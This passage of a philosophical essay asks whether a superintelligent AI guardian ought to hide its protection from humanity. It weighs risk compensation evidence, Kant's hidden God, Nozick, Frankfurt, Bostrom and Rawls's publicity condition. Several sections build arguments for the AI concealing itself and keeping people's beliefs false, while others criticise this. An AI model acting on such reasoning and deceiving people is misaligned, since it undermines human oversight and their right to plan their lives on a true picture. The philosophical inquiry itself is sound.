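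This is a real argument for secrecy, but it assumes that the guardian protects the climber and not the person she lands on. *D* is the harm to others that remains after the guardian's help. If the guardian averts 90% of their losses too, the original harm must be more than 450 for *D* to exceed 45. So harm to others is a good reason for secrecy only if the guardian protects them much less than it protects the careless person, or if the harm is very large compared with what the careless person risks.

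The guardian could instead act openly and make anyone who has an accident pay for the harm to others. With *D* at 50, the total cost is 52 if the guardian hides and 55.6 if it is open and charges nothing. With the charge, people choose a middling amount of care (0.48) and the total falls to 45.6. A charge that the guardian can reliably collect never does worse than hiding, because it makes people weigh all the costs, whereas a hidden guardian leaves them with whatever amount of care their false belief produces. The two are equal only when *D* is 90, where that belief happens to produce the right amount. Charges work badly when nobody can tell who caused an accident or when the culprit can't pay, though an almost omniscient guardian would have less trouble than a court in establishing the cause. Underhill similarly proposes that drug regulators first test for risk compensation, then try to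 modify users' behaviour, and only then consider restricting access to the drug.

Mistaken beliefs about the guardian are a better reason for hiding when the guardian is weak. Suppose people believe that the guardian averts 90% of their losses when it averts only 10%. They take almost no care, and the total cost to each of them is 83.2, compared with 58 if they had never heard of it. People with that belief would be better off not knowing about the guardian whenever its true share was below 45%. But if the guardian told them the truth and they believed it, their cost would be 57.6, slightly less than if it hid. Mistakes therefore justify hiding only if people cannot take in accurate information. Overconfidence hardly matters if the guardian really does avert 90% of losses. People who believe it averts everything take no care at all, and their cost is 10 instead of 9.6.

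A false belief in danger can save lives. Underhill cites a study suggesting that belief in "ghost month", when people in southern China think the risk of harm is higher, reduces drownings because they avoid swimming. But those who stay out of the water also lose a month of swimming, which the drowning figures don't measure.

The value of care itself is harder to model. A climber who enjoys handling ropes well will consider that when she decides whether to bring one, so hiding the guardian doesn't benefit her. Hiding the guardian could help only if she overlooks the value of being careful, or if knowing about the guardian would destroy that value, as some people think it would destroy the meaning of effort.

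### How much care drivers and cyclists give up

People in the model take nine-tenths less care when they learn about the guardian. Real drivers seem to cut back much less, though one experiment found no overall benefit from a safety measure that should have helped.

Antilock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking so that the driver can steer while braking hard. An analysis of crash records predicted that they would prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes in Germany. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports a later test with taxi drivers in Munich, whom researchers randomly assigned to cars with or without the brakes. The researchers expected drivers to cancel the benefit by driving less cautiously. Accident records from 1981 to 1983 showed no overall difference in crash rates between the groups, although the kinds of crashes differed. The researchers studied the drivers'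 behaviour in 1985 and 1986 and identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that reckless drivers had chosen the better brakes. But the drivers who had the brakes also knew they had them, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of knowing from the effect of the brakes. The brakes may prevent some kinds of crash and contribute to others even if nobody changes how they drive. Still, the result matches an argument from the late 1930s, quoted in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), that a driver with better brakes soon learns her new stopping distance and leaves only the same relative margin as before.

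American researchers looked for the same behaviour and didn't find it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) lent drivers instrumented cars for two months, with antilock brakes for one month and ordinary brakes for the other. The type of brake made no significant difference to any measure of their driving. NHTSA also compared the speeds of passing cars and found no sign that antilock brakes had changed how people drove. A month may be too short for drivers to learn what new brakes allow, and Munich's taxi drivers had more practice and perhaps more reason to hurry. Still, the American results make it hard to treat the taxi experiment as typical.

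The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known claim that drivers cancel their own protection by taking less care. According to Underhill, Peltzman examined American safety rules in 1975 and found that they had not reduced the overall highway death rate, partly because fewer drivers but more pedestrians were dying. If he had been right, protecting drivers would clearly have harmed others. But later researchers rejected his model, and according to an assessment that Underhill quotes, any loss of care is far too small to outweigh the benefit of the devices. The devices Peltzman considered also included steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, which few drivers would notice, so it is hard to see how drivers could have compensated for them.

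More recent results vary with the device and the driver. In *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) used Israeli records of 2.6 million cars to study systems that warn a driver who is drifting out of lane, closing on the car in front or approaching a pedestrian. Car models with these systems collected roughly 11 to 14% more speeding tickets than similar models without them. Once the researchers allowed for how many parking tickets each model collected, the difference appeared only among models whose drivers were prone to breaking rules. They compared car models, not the same drivers before and after a purchase, so fast drivers may simply have bought better-equipped cars. They mention a similar dispute over airbags, where one study found more aggressive driving and another attributed the pattern to who bought the cars.

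Vertlib and colleagues cite American research in which motorcycle helmet laws reduced deaths by 29 to 33%, a figure that already includes the effect of any riders taking less care. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road safety centre, concluded from a review that behaviour "sometimes" offsets the intended effects of safety measures. The road studies suggest that people often reduce their care little or not at all, that some drivers reduce it noticeably, and that the reduction rarely cancels the whole benefit.

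A bicycle helmet experiment may seem to show that even protection people don't know about makes them take more risks. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) fitted 80 adults with an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, and told them the headgear was only there to hold it. Participants pressed a button to inflate a balloon on a screen. Each press earned pretend money, which they lost if the balloon burst before they banked it. On balloons that did not burst, the helmet group averaged 40.4 presses and the cap group 31.1. The helmet group also scored higher on a questionnaire about thrill-seeking.

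Critics, including Igor Radun and colleagues in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* (2018), reject the conclusion that helmets make cyclists compensate by taking more risks. A helmet can't protect anyone from a bursting balloon, so the participants had no extra protection to compensate for. Gamble and Walker themselves suggest instead that the helmet unconsciously brings ideas of safety to mind, which make people bolder in general. They also discuss an experiment on a real hill, where regular helmet users rode more cautiously without their helmets but other cyclists did not speed up when they put one on. Gamble and Walker's own finding comes from only 80 people playing one computer game, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. If it is right, hiding a guardian would not prevent this kind of boldness, because people don't need to know about any protection to be affected.

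### HIV-prevention drugs

Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is medication that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Critics feared that people on PrEP would stop using condoms. That could weaken the protection against HIV and spread other infections, such as syphilis and chlamydia. Those other infections are a real example of *D*, since they harm partners and PrEP does not prevent them.

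Ideally, researchers would measure the effect of knowing by giving everyone the drug and telling only some of them that it works, which would directly compare an open guardian with a hidden one. Underhill rejects such a design as unethical because people who thought they had a placebo might stop taking their pills. *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* explains that comparing the drug and placebo groups in an ordinary blinded trial can't reveal risk compensation, because nobody in either group knows whether they have the drug.

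Marcus, Glidden and colleagues (2013), in *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial*, avoided this problem by grouping participants according to what they believed they were taking. The trial enrolled 2,499 men who have sex with men and transgender women in six countries. After 12 weeks, 553 participants believed they had the drug, 223 believed they had the placebo, and most of the rest didn't know. Among those who had reported no receptive anal sex without a condom before the trial, participants who believed they had the drug were no more likely to start than those who believed they had the placebo. The ratio between the groups was 0.9, with a plausible range from 0.6 to 1.4.

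The believers had also had more partners before they took any pills, 12.8 on average compared with 7.7. Someone who looked only at their behaviour during the trial could easily have blamed the drug for a difference that was already there. But the trial was a weak test of what confident people would do, because fewer than a quarter of participants thought at that stage that PrEP was highly effective, and all participants received regular advice about reducing risk.

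Later studies followed people who knew what they were taking. In Senegal, Toh, Lépine and colleagues (2025) randomly chose which sex workers to refer for PrEP first (*Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*). Referral raised the share of women using the drug by 34.5 percentage points. Referred women were also 11 percentage points more likely to say they had used condoms with all of their last three clients, the opposite of risk compensation. However, the researchers could analyse only 308 of the 500 women and relied on self-reports.

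*PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* avoided the problem of self-reports by testing for biological traces of semen, and found no increase in unprotected sex. The women often missed pills, though, so they may not have felt well protected. In *Oral preexposure prophylaxis use and the risk of bacterial sexually transmitted infections*, Mukasa, Kinuthia and colleagues (2026) followed 650 women in Kenya and tested them for chlamydia and gonorrhoea. About 19% caught at least one infection, both among women who started PrEP at the outset and among those who declined it. Since the women made that choice themselves, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

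The evidence for compensation is stronger among men who have sex with men. Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019), in *Give PrEP a chance*, argue that researchers should move on from the concept, but discuss a review of studies with informed users that suggested a decline in condom use, perhaps confined to men who already had sex without condoms. *HIV Preventive Measures' Adoption Among Men Who Have Sex With Men*, a review of research in West and Central Africa, includes a four-country study in which men who used PrEP more also had more anal sex without condoms. Toh and colleagues observe that compensation appears more often in newer studies, and that this would make sense if people were learning how well the drug works. If so, the early trials are a poor guide to how people would respond to a guardian that everyone knows to be reliable. People would trust it more than trial participants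 trusted an unproven pill, and would probably change their behaviour more.

Even a large change in behaviour may not cancel strong protection. If a measure averts 90% of the harm from each accident, accidents have to become ten times as common to cancel the benefit. For a drug that prevents more than 99% of infections, risky encounters would have to increase more than a hundredfold. Antilock brakes protect much less. If they would otherwise have prevented 10 to 15% of severe crashes, drivers need to become only slightly more dangerous to cancel the benefit. So when people cancel their own protection, it was probably weak, whereas a superintelligent guardian's protection would be strong. The drug gives no protection against the other infections, though, so any increase in those is a real loss.

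### Passivity and unearned wealth

The nearest evidence on passivity concerns people who come into money and no longer need to work. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie thought that large inheritances sapped the energy of heirs. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen tested this idea in *The Carnegie Conjecture* (1993) by comparing tax records from before and after people inherited. A single person who received about $150,000 was roughly four times as likely to leave the labour force as one who received less than $25,000.

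Heirs often see an inheritance coming, so some of them may have planned to retire anyway. Lotteries avoid this problem because chance decides who wins. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), by David Cesarini and colleagues, found a small but lasting drop in Swedish winners' earnings, equal to about 1.1% of the prize each year. Someone who won a million kronor would earn around 11,000 kronor less each year.

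Both studies are indirect evidence of how people would respond to learning of a guardian. An heir has money to spend, whereas someone who learns of a guardian has only lost a reason to worry and still has to pay rent. Leaving a job also doesn't make a person passive, since she may have left to raise children or write music. Neither study shows whether people who feel safe from catastrophe stop trying to solve problems in general.

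The epidemiologist who retrains as a pastry cook is a harder case than the climber, because most of the benefit of her work goes to others. But if the guardian handles epidemics, those others lose little when she leaves, and they gain her work as a pastry cook. Her change of career does damage only if it leaves a problem that the guardian will not solve, or if the guardian might fail and nobody would remember how to fight an epidemic. If the guardian were hidden, people would keep those skills alive without planning to, whereas an open guardian would have to persuade them to pay for epidemiologists they might never need, as countries pay for armies in peacetime.

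## When knowing of a protector would undermine virtue, effort or meaning

Kant described a harm that, unlike drivers braking later or heirs stopping work, would not show up in statistics, because people's outward behaviour would improve. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), seven years before he published the publicity test, he argued that it is good for people not to know for certain that God exists. If they knew, they would do everything morality requires, but their actions would have no moral worth.

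### Kant's hidden God

The passage ends a discussion of the highest good, which for Kant is perfect virtue together with the happiness that virtue deserves. He thinks people ought to pursue it, and that it is possible only if there is a God to match happiness to virtue and an immortal soul with unlimited time to improve. But his earlier *Critique of Pure Reason* concluded that nobody can know whether either exists. Nature therefore seems to have given people a goal and withheld the information they most need to pursue it.

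Kant asks what would happen if nature had let people know that God rewards virtue and punishes vice. He answers that "God and eternity with their awful majesty would stand unceasingly before our eyes" (in the translation quoted in Shaul (2024), *Kant on the 'Wise Adaptation' of Our Cognitive Faculties*). People would then obey the moral law, mostly from fear and occasionally from hope. Kant holds that an action has moral worth only if the person does it because it is right. Since nobody would act for that reason, human conduct would resemble a puppet show, with all the right gestures but "no life in the figures".

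If God hides for this reason, his secrecy is effect-dependent. The benefit he wants for people depends on their motives, and in Kant's example knowing of him changes those motives, even though the people don't rebel against him or resent him.

Philosophers disagree about what Kant meant to prove and whether he succeeded. According to Shaul, Eric Watkins (2009) reads the passage as an argument that we do not know God exists. If we knew, we would have to act from hope or fear, and nothing we did could have moral worth. But some of what we do can have moral worth, so we do not know. Watkins thinks this argument fails by Kant's own standards. Children begin by behaving well for rewards and later learn to do what is right for its own sake, so an incentive to behave well need not stop anyone from developing a better motive. Kant also believes that people can always act from duty, whatever else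 they want.

Tyler Paytas defends Kant with a different reconstruction, first in *God's Awful Majesty Before Our Eyes* (2017) and then for a wider audience in *Of Providence and Puppet Shows* (2019):

1. To develop virtue, a person has to experience a conflict between self-interest and the moral law.
2. If God revealed himself, nobody would experience such a conflict.
3. So nobody could develop virtue.
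4. Without the possibility of virtue, human existence would be meaningless.
5. So God would make human existence meaningless by revealing himself.
6. A perfectly rational God would not choose to do that.
7. So God can be perfectly rational and still hide.

The first step relies on another of Kant's examples, in which a prince threatens to hang a man unless he gives false evidence against an innocent person. The man can't be sure he would refuse, but he has to admit that he could. He discovers that he can act against even his desire to stay alive. Paytas thinks the man could not have learned this if he had been certain that God exists, because refusing would then have looked like the prudent choice.

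Paytas can therefore reply to Watkins that a person can act from duty when duty and self-interest agree, but only if the two have at some time seemed to her to conflict. His argument also avoids a problem with simpler arguments that knowledge of God would take away people's freedom to do wrong. The philosopher J. L. Schellenberg points out that people with firm religious beliefs still sin, as Paul the apostle did. Paytas can accept this, since he claims only that people who knew God existed could not see good conduct as a real sacrifice of their happiness.

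Shaul thinks both reconstructions give Kant the wrong conclusion. Kant assumes that people cannot know God rather than trying to prove it, and he asks whether human faculties suit human purposes, not whether God is rational. Shaul's own reconstruction has 13 premises and the conclusion that our faculties are "wisely adapted", because knowledge of God would have made the highest good impossible. Shaul does not decide whether the argument is sound. One of his doubts is whether people have to experience a conflict between duty and self-interest or could just imagine one. Kant recommends telling pupils about people who refused to give false evidence against Anne Boleyn, which suggests that a story might be enough.

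A guardian would raise Kant's problem only if it removed the personal risk or sacrifice involved in doing right. An AI that only deflected asteroids would still leave people with many promises that are hard to keep. But suppose a guardian saved every honest person from the gallows. If people knew this, the man in Kant's example would risk nothing by telling the truth. If the guardian stayed hidden, the man would refuse the prince believing he was about to die, and his courage would be real even if the guardian then saved him. Virtue of this kind depends on what a person believes and why she acts, so a hidden guardian could preserve it completely.

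The argument does not clearly support hiding from everyone forever. Paytas considers why God doesn't reveal himself to people who have already had the crucial experience, and suggests that virtue may require a continual struggle. This suggestion is more speculative than his main claim. If people need the experience only once, the argument gives a guardian a reason to hide from the young but not from adults who have had it, and the guardian would probably need those adults to keep the secret too.

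Paytas also extends his argument to explain why God allows disease and natural disasters. If injuries healed instantly, people would soon conclude that somebody was looking after them, and if earthquakes struck only empty land, geologists would be baffled. A God who wants to stay hidden may therefore have to let some people suffer. Paytas offers this as a possible explanation and admits that nobody can be certain that hiding requires as much suffering as there is.

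A hidden guardian would face the same restriction. The accident model assumed that open and hidden guardians could avert the same 90% of losses, but a hidden one can avert only those whose absence would not look suspicious. It might stop a new virus before any doctor had heard of it, but it could not cure every existing cancer overnight. The patients it left to die would be sacrificed for other people's moral development. Some would be small children, who could not develop virtue from the experience themselves.

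### What Kant could publish

Kant published this reason for God's hiddenness, but anyone who accepts it is still uncertain whether God exists. The reason is only that if there is a God, he does people a favour by not making himself obvious. Kant would have had to prove that God exists to defeat God's purpose. Tegmark has likewise described a protector god in print, and if there is one, Tegmark hasn't exposed it.

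So a policy that depends on a secret can have a justification that doesn't need to be secret. A guardian could not announce "I exist and I am hiding from you", but anybody can publish the principle that a protector should hide from people who would be worse off for knowing about it. Whether the guardian passes Kant's test then depends on which of these counts as its maxim. *The Affirmative Principle of Publicity* made a similar move when it took the date out of the police raid, and the same worry applies here, that almost any secret policy follows from some principle vague enough to publish.

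Still, because Kant published his claim about human motives, Watkins could argue that it was false. People could likewise criticize published reasons for a guardian to hide without knowing whether a guardian existed. But they could not check whether a particular guardian was hiding for the reason they had discussed.

Kant's example gives only limited support to a hidden guardian, for two further reasons. First, his God hides by leaving his existence uncertain, and Kant wants people to have faith that he exists. Nothing in the passage defends planting false evidence. Second, uncertainty is enough to protect virtue on Kant's account, but it would not be enough to protect caution. In the accident model, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a guardian exists and would avert 90% of her losses chooses a level of care of 0.44, compared with 0.8 if she has never heard of one. A guardian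 that hides to keep people careful would therefore have to prevent them from thinking its existence that likely.

It is also unclear whether Kant saw God's hiddenness as an exception to the publicity test. The test covers actions that affect other people's rights, and he may have thought that nobody has a right to certainty about God. On Shaul's reading, Kant is discussing what human minds can know, not defending anyone's decision to hide. Still, the passage shows that Kant recognised a good that knowledge could destroy even if nobody objected.

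### Aims that work only as side effects

People in Kant's scenario cannot earn moral credit by aiming at the reward for it. The social theorist Jon Elster describes a wider class of such cases in *States that are essentially by-products* (1981, online 2016). An essential by-product is a state that can come about only as a side effect of actions people take for other ends. Trying to produce it directly prevents it, just as someone who tries hard to be spontaneous fails because they are trying.

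Elster, in *The Market and the Forum* (1986), applies the idea to political theorists, from John Stuart Mill to Carole Pateman, who value democratic participation because it educates participants. Elster agrees that participation can have such benefits, but only if people are trying to achieve something else. He quotes the historian E. P. Thompson, who defended a rally by saying that Chartism, the nineteenth-century British campaign for political reform, was "terribly good for the Chartists" even though they never got their Charter. Elster replies that the Chartists gained self-respect because they thought they might win, and would not have gained it if they had marched for the sake of self-respect.

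He concludes that people who design a constitution may privately have such benefits in mind, but "cannot coherently invoke them in public". Suppose the founders of a state let each town run its own schools because arguing about schools will make the residents better citizens. If the founders announce that this is their only reason, and that the towns' decisions make no difference, the residents have nothing serious to argue about. The residents may approve of the aim, but the announcement still defeats it, so the founders' maxim is self-frustrating without provoking any opposition.

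Elster is discussing coherence here and does not say whether keeping quiet would be wrong. He also does not object to Alexis de Tocqueville's praise of American democracy for such side effects, because Tocqueville was assessing an existing system from a distance. Americans could read his book and go on running their towns. The founders could also say publicly that towns would make good decisions about schools and that residents would learn something in the process. They would need secrecy only if the side effect were the main justification.

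The same applies to a guardian that lets people fight floods because the struggle gives them self-respect. If their walls do keep the water out, the guardian can mention self-respect as a further benefit. If the guardian would keep the city dry whatever people built, the walls serve only to give them self-respect, and telling them so would destroy it.

A false belief can be enough to produce such benefits. If the British government had secretly resolved never to grant the Charter, the Chartists would have gained just as much self-respect from campaigning for it. Meaning may be harder to produce this way, because people who want their efforts to matter do not just want to believe that they do.

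### What hiding a constant guardian preserves

A guardian could affect whether the flood engineer is motivated to do her work, whether she believes it matters, and whether it does matter. Any of these can be present without the others. A retired engineer may happily build model dams that protect nobody. A depressed engineer may be convinced that her work is vital and still be unable to get out of bed. Another may work hard on a dam she believes is needed, unaware that the last residents of the valley below have just moved away.

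Suppose a guardian secretly prevents every failure in a city. It diverts storms and reinforces foundations, so the city would stay dry even if its engineer built useless flood walls. By hiding, the guardian can keep her motivated and let her go on believing that the city needs her, but the belief would still be false.

In *The Experience Machine* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument that the belief is not enough. He imagined a machine that could make someone feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated, without knowing it, in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Nozick thought that people would refuse to plug in for life, partly because they want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them. The philosopher Roger Crisp, quoted in the New Statesman (2025), sums up Nozick's view as the idea that a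 good life has to be "in contact with reality".

The engineer has much more contact with reality than the person in the tank. Her walls, her colleagues and the dry streets are all real. Her position is closer to that of the artist in another of Nozick's examples, from 1989. Few parents would want their child to live a life in which she takes pride in her art while critics and friends only pretend to admire it, even if she never finds out. Nozick's artist wants her work to be good, and is pleased because she thinks it is. If the engineer likewise wants to protect the city, the feeling of having protected it is not what she wants. It would not help much if everyone else had the same illusion. Nozick thinks sharing a tank with other people might make the experience machine less objectionable, but still objectionable.

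Nozick also considers a "result machine", which produces in the world whatever result a person would have produced. This solves the problem that nothing real comes of her efforts, but he finds it disturbing that such machines live our lives for us. With a constant guardian, the engineer really does build walls and the city really does stay dry, but the walls are not what keeps it dry.

None of this shows that the guardian should tell her. If it is going to prevent every flood anyway, telling her would take away a comforting belief, and the city still would not need her wall. Someone who thinks that only experiences count will prefer that she never finds out. Nozick would say that the truth has value in itself, but he asked whether life in the experience machine could be the best life, not how to choose between two lives that both lack something important. The practical reason to tell her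 is that she could then spend her thirty years on work that mattered, but this applies only if the guardian has left such work to be done.

The argument from lost meaning is an odd defence of a hidden, constant guardian, because the guardian's protection is what makes a person's work pointless, and secrecy only stops her from noticing. Someone who cared whether human effort mattered would first ask the guardian to do less. Tegmark's protector god seems open to this criticism, since it preserves people's *feeling* of control.

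### A guardian that might never act

A standby guardian does less, because it would step in only to prevent a catastrophe. If people manage well, it may never have to act.

Harry Frankfurt (1969) invented a similar figure in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* to refute the principle that a person is morally responsible for what she did only if she could have done otherwise. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. If Black sees that Jones is about to decide against it, he will force Jones to do it, by a threat, hypnosis or interference with his brain. But Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt thinks Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, although Jones had no alternative. In a footnote, Frankfurt mentions that Nozick had already used an example of the same general type in lectures.

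If the engineer's wall holds while a standby guardian watches, she is in much the same position. The guardian would have propped the wall up if necessary but never had to, so she is correct if she believes that her wall kept the water out.

Philosophers still dispute Frankfurt's conclusion. One reply, which *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls the "flicker of freedom" response, is that Jones did have a small alternative. Black has to wait for some sign of what Jones is about to decide, and Jones could have given a different sign. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* rejects Frankfurt's strategy from a compatibilist standpoint, on which people can be free even if earlier causes determine what they do. The engineer's case doesn't depend on this dispute, because the guardian controls only whether the city floods, whereas Black controls what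 Jones decides. The engineer could have built a bad wall or become a dentist, so she has the alternatives that Frankfurt's critics think responsibility requires.

Her work keeps the city dry, but the city would have stayed dry without it. Imagine a swimmer who pulls a drowning child out of the sea while a lifeguard stands ready to dive in. She has saved the child, and it would be absurd to tell her that she had wasted her time. But if the beach had been empty, the child's life would have depended on her, and she might reasonably feel that she had done something more important. In the same way, people with a standby guardian can still save each other from catastrophe, but their survival doesn't depend on their doing so.

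Constant and standby guardians differ in degree. Suppose a hundred engineers each build a flood wall for a different city, and three of the walls would fail without help. A standby guardian props up those three. The other 97 engineers correctly believe that their walls held on their own, but if the guardian hides, none of the hundred can tell whether her wall needed help. If the guardian reports what it did, the 97 have better evidence that they achieved something, and the other three can look for the fault and build better walls.

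Knowing about the guardian might still change what the engineers do. In another of Frankfurt's examples, Jones knows about the pressure on him. He has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. He would have given in to the threat, but he acts for his original reasons. Frankfurt thinks that this Jones is fully responsible, but that a Jones who panicked and forgot his decision would not be. Similarly, an engineer who has heard of the guardian could keep building because she wants the city to have a sound wall. Whether she does depends on her motivation, and Frankfurt admits that it can be very hard to know which of two sufficient reasons someone acted on.

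Secrecy is useful for a standby guardian if knowing about the guardian would make people stop trying. It isn't needed to make their efforts real, because the guardian already ensures that by not intervening.

### What is left to strive for

If everyone knew that a guardian had ruled out catastrophe, they might wonder whether anything important remained for them to do. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) considers a more extreme version of this problem, a "post-instrumental" world in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, Bostrom regards the loss of paid work as a relatively shallow problem, and the deeper one is that even private projects would become unnecessary. Tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept, and an AI could edit new knowledge into their brains without any study.

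In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. Without it, people might turn into "contented pleasure blobs". A standby guardian would remove very little of this exoskeleton because, unlike the machines Bostrom imagines, which do everything for people, it would decline to do much of what it could. People would still have to cook, study for exams and repair their marriages, and they could fail at all of these. Hardly anyone is motivated by preventing human extinction. Those who are, such as some epidemiologists, would lose that purpose if they knew of the guardian, but could go on believing in it if the guardian stayed hidden.

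How much remains at stake depends on what counts as a catastrophe. A guardian that acts only to prevent extinction may stand by during a war that kills millions. If it prevents every early death, doctors and firefighters lose the stakes that make their work urgent. To preserve real stakes, the guardian must sometimes allow harm. Bostrom suggests in the interview that eliminating the bad things in life might be reason enough to want utopia, and it is hard to imagine telling the parents of a dying child that the guardian held back so that doctors could feel needed. Whether or not the guardian is secret, it has to decide how much suffering to allow for the sake of meaning.

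Bostrom describes some purposes that don't require anyone to be in danger. People can adopt an arbitrary goal and limit how they may reach it, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. The Independent gives his example of climbing Mount Everest, which nobody inherently needs to do. Bostrom calls such purposes artificial, but thinks other people can provide more natural ones. If a friend wants you to do something yourself, and you care about what she wants, nobody else can do it for you. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, mentions a wedding speech, where even a good one might disappoint the couple if an AI wrote it. Traditions are similar, because a community doesn't keep up its rituals by having robots perform them.

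Bostrom also suspects that people overlook "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape, while they attend to more urgent problems. He compares these values to stars that are invisible in daylight.

It is uncertain whether all this would be enough. Hammerton notes that on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people could not do if all their efforts were redundant. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough for a meaningful life. But Hammerton points out that Bostrom does not defend his theory of meaning systematically against its rivals, or explain how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning. Metz's requirement is easier to meet under a standby guardian, since people can still produce a great deal.

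These purposes also count against the claim that people must believe the world needs them to care about what they do. A golfer knows that she could drop the ball in the hole by hand, and it doesn't spoil the game. Elster's chess player, who has to care about winning to enjoy playing, also knows that nothing else depends on the result. Secret help would spoil these activities. If an AI invisibly corrected the golfer's putts, she would not really be playing golf, and a constant guardian who stays hidden does roughly the same to the flood engineer. But golfers usually have other things in their lives that need doing, so the comparison can't settle how people would live with an open guardian.

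An open standby guardian could also discourage effort if everybody knew exactly when it would step in. A town with a cracked dam might let the crack grow until the guardian had to act, instead of paying for a repair while the danger was still small. As with careless climbers, this is a reason to hide the guardian's rules for stepping in, but not its existence.

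## Other grounds for requiring publicity, and whether they need an objector

Suppose the flood engineer approves of everything the guardian does for her city, but is furious that it let her spend thirty years on walls the city didn't need. Kant's argument doesn't cover this complaint, because she would not have opposed the plan. Philosophers have also defended publicity on other grounds, most of which concern how ignorance affects people, not what they would do if they found out.

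### Objecting to the policy and objecting to the concealment

What the guardian does can be described narrowly, as protecting the city, or widely, as protecting the city and stopping people from finding out. Someone can approve of the protection and reject the concealment, just as the girl on the bus might be glad that her father was close by but angry that he hadn't told her.

The publicity test can condemn secrecy kept only for its effects if we apply it to the wide description. Suppose the guardian announces that it has been protecting people and hiding the fact to keep them careful. Some people take less care, which is not a complaint against anyone. Others insist that it never hide such a thing from them again, which rules out wiping their memories and starting over. If they have a good moral reason to insist, then justified opposition helps to frustrate the policy, and under Luban's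 repair that is a sign of injustice.

People who object to the guardian's secret have to point to something they lose by not knowing it. If the secrecy itself were reason enough, the test would rule out any secret that somebody disliked, and the claim that secrecy is wrong would be circular.

They don't need to have complained, though, since nobody can complain about a secret she has never heard of. De Lazari-Radek and Singer, in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010; Polish version *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, 2013), defend some moral secrecy but describe a harm it can do without the victim ever noticing. For example, an author wants her friends to be honest about her work, but they sometimes praise it insincerely because they are afraid of discouraging her, and she never finds out. If a life goes well to the extent that a person gets what she wants, hers has gone worse, although it feels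 the same. Sidgwick would have denied this, because he thought that only states of consciousness have ultimate value.

Sometimes there is no such objection. Hardly any pupil has plans that depend on when the fire alarm will ring. A reader of detective novels doesn't want to be told who the murderer is, and some people might feel the same way about a guardian. Others may have agreed beforehand not to be told. But a city will contain both people who want to know and people who don't, and a guardian that hides its existence can hardly tell only some of them.

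### Planning a life on a true picture

Kantian philosophers think it is wrong to leave people planning their lives around something false. *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (Eggleston 2013) quotes Onora O'Neill, who says that we must not treat others as "lesser mortals" who can't share our principles, and Allen Wood, who thinks that morality is entirely about people directing their own lives. The engineer carefully directed her life around a danger that a constant guardian had already removed. She can complain about being left to do this while approving of the guardian's protection.

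Eggleston describes a Kantian way to test such complaints by asking whether the deceiver could justify the deception face to face to the person deceived. The guardian might tell the engineer that she would have been miserable if she had known. She could answer that there were other things she could have built, and that it was for her to decide whether to be miserable about the walls. The head teacher would find it much easier to justify the deception to a pupil who had got cold during the fire drill.

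A person's complaint is stronger the more of their life depends on the hidden fact. An astronomer who searches for dangerous asteroids has a stronger complaint than a baker. People also have a weaker complaint against a standby guardian than against a constant one. For example, if the engineer's wall held without help, she was right about what kept the city dry and wrong only about what would have happened if the wall had failed.

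John Rawls applied a similar idea to politics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that citizens have a weighty interest in political autonomy, which means understanding the justification for the constraints they live under and freely endorsing those constraints. A protector god that arranges elections and careers constrains people in ways they can't see, so they can't endorse the constraints, even if they would on learning of them. A guardian that has only deflected an asteroid constrains them very little. Some critics deny that the interest in political autonomy is weighty enough to restrict how governments justify their actions.

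Rawls's publicity condition, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is stricter. The people who choose principles of justice for their society must assume that everyone will know the principles, and know that everyone else knows them. In a passage that Eggleston quotes, Rawls says that this general awareness "should have desirable effects". A principle that works well only while people don't know about it therefore fails, even if everyone would approve of it. This is the most direct condemnation of effect-dependent secrecy by any of these philosophers, but it applies to principles, not to every fact about how someone carries them out. Everyone could know that a principle lets a protector hide and still not know whether a protector exists.

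The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three arguments for Rawls's condition. One is the argument from autonomy. Another is that institutions last longer when people can see that they are just, which matters little to a guardian that doesn't need anyone's support. The third appeals to civic friendship, the good that citizens share when they work together to keep their institutions just and can see each other doing it. Rawls compares them to an orchestra that takes pride in a good performance. If a constant guardian secretly corrected every unfair verdict and rigged election, the citizens would be more like musicians miming to a recording. They would have lost this good even if all of them wanted the verdicts corrected. A guardian that left the courts alone would not take it from them.

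### Mistakes that nobody has noticed

John Stuart Mill defended publicity because people behave better when they have to explain themselves. In an argument for open voting, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that publicity forces everyone to work out "before he acts, what he shall say if called to account". He thought this discipline would work even if the people watching were not especially wise. They don't have to be hostile either, since an auditor can be useful to a company she admires.

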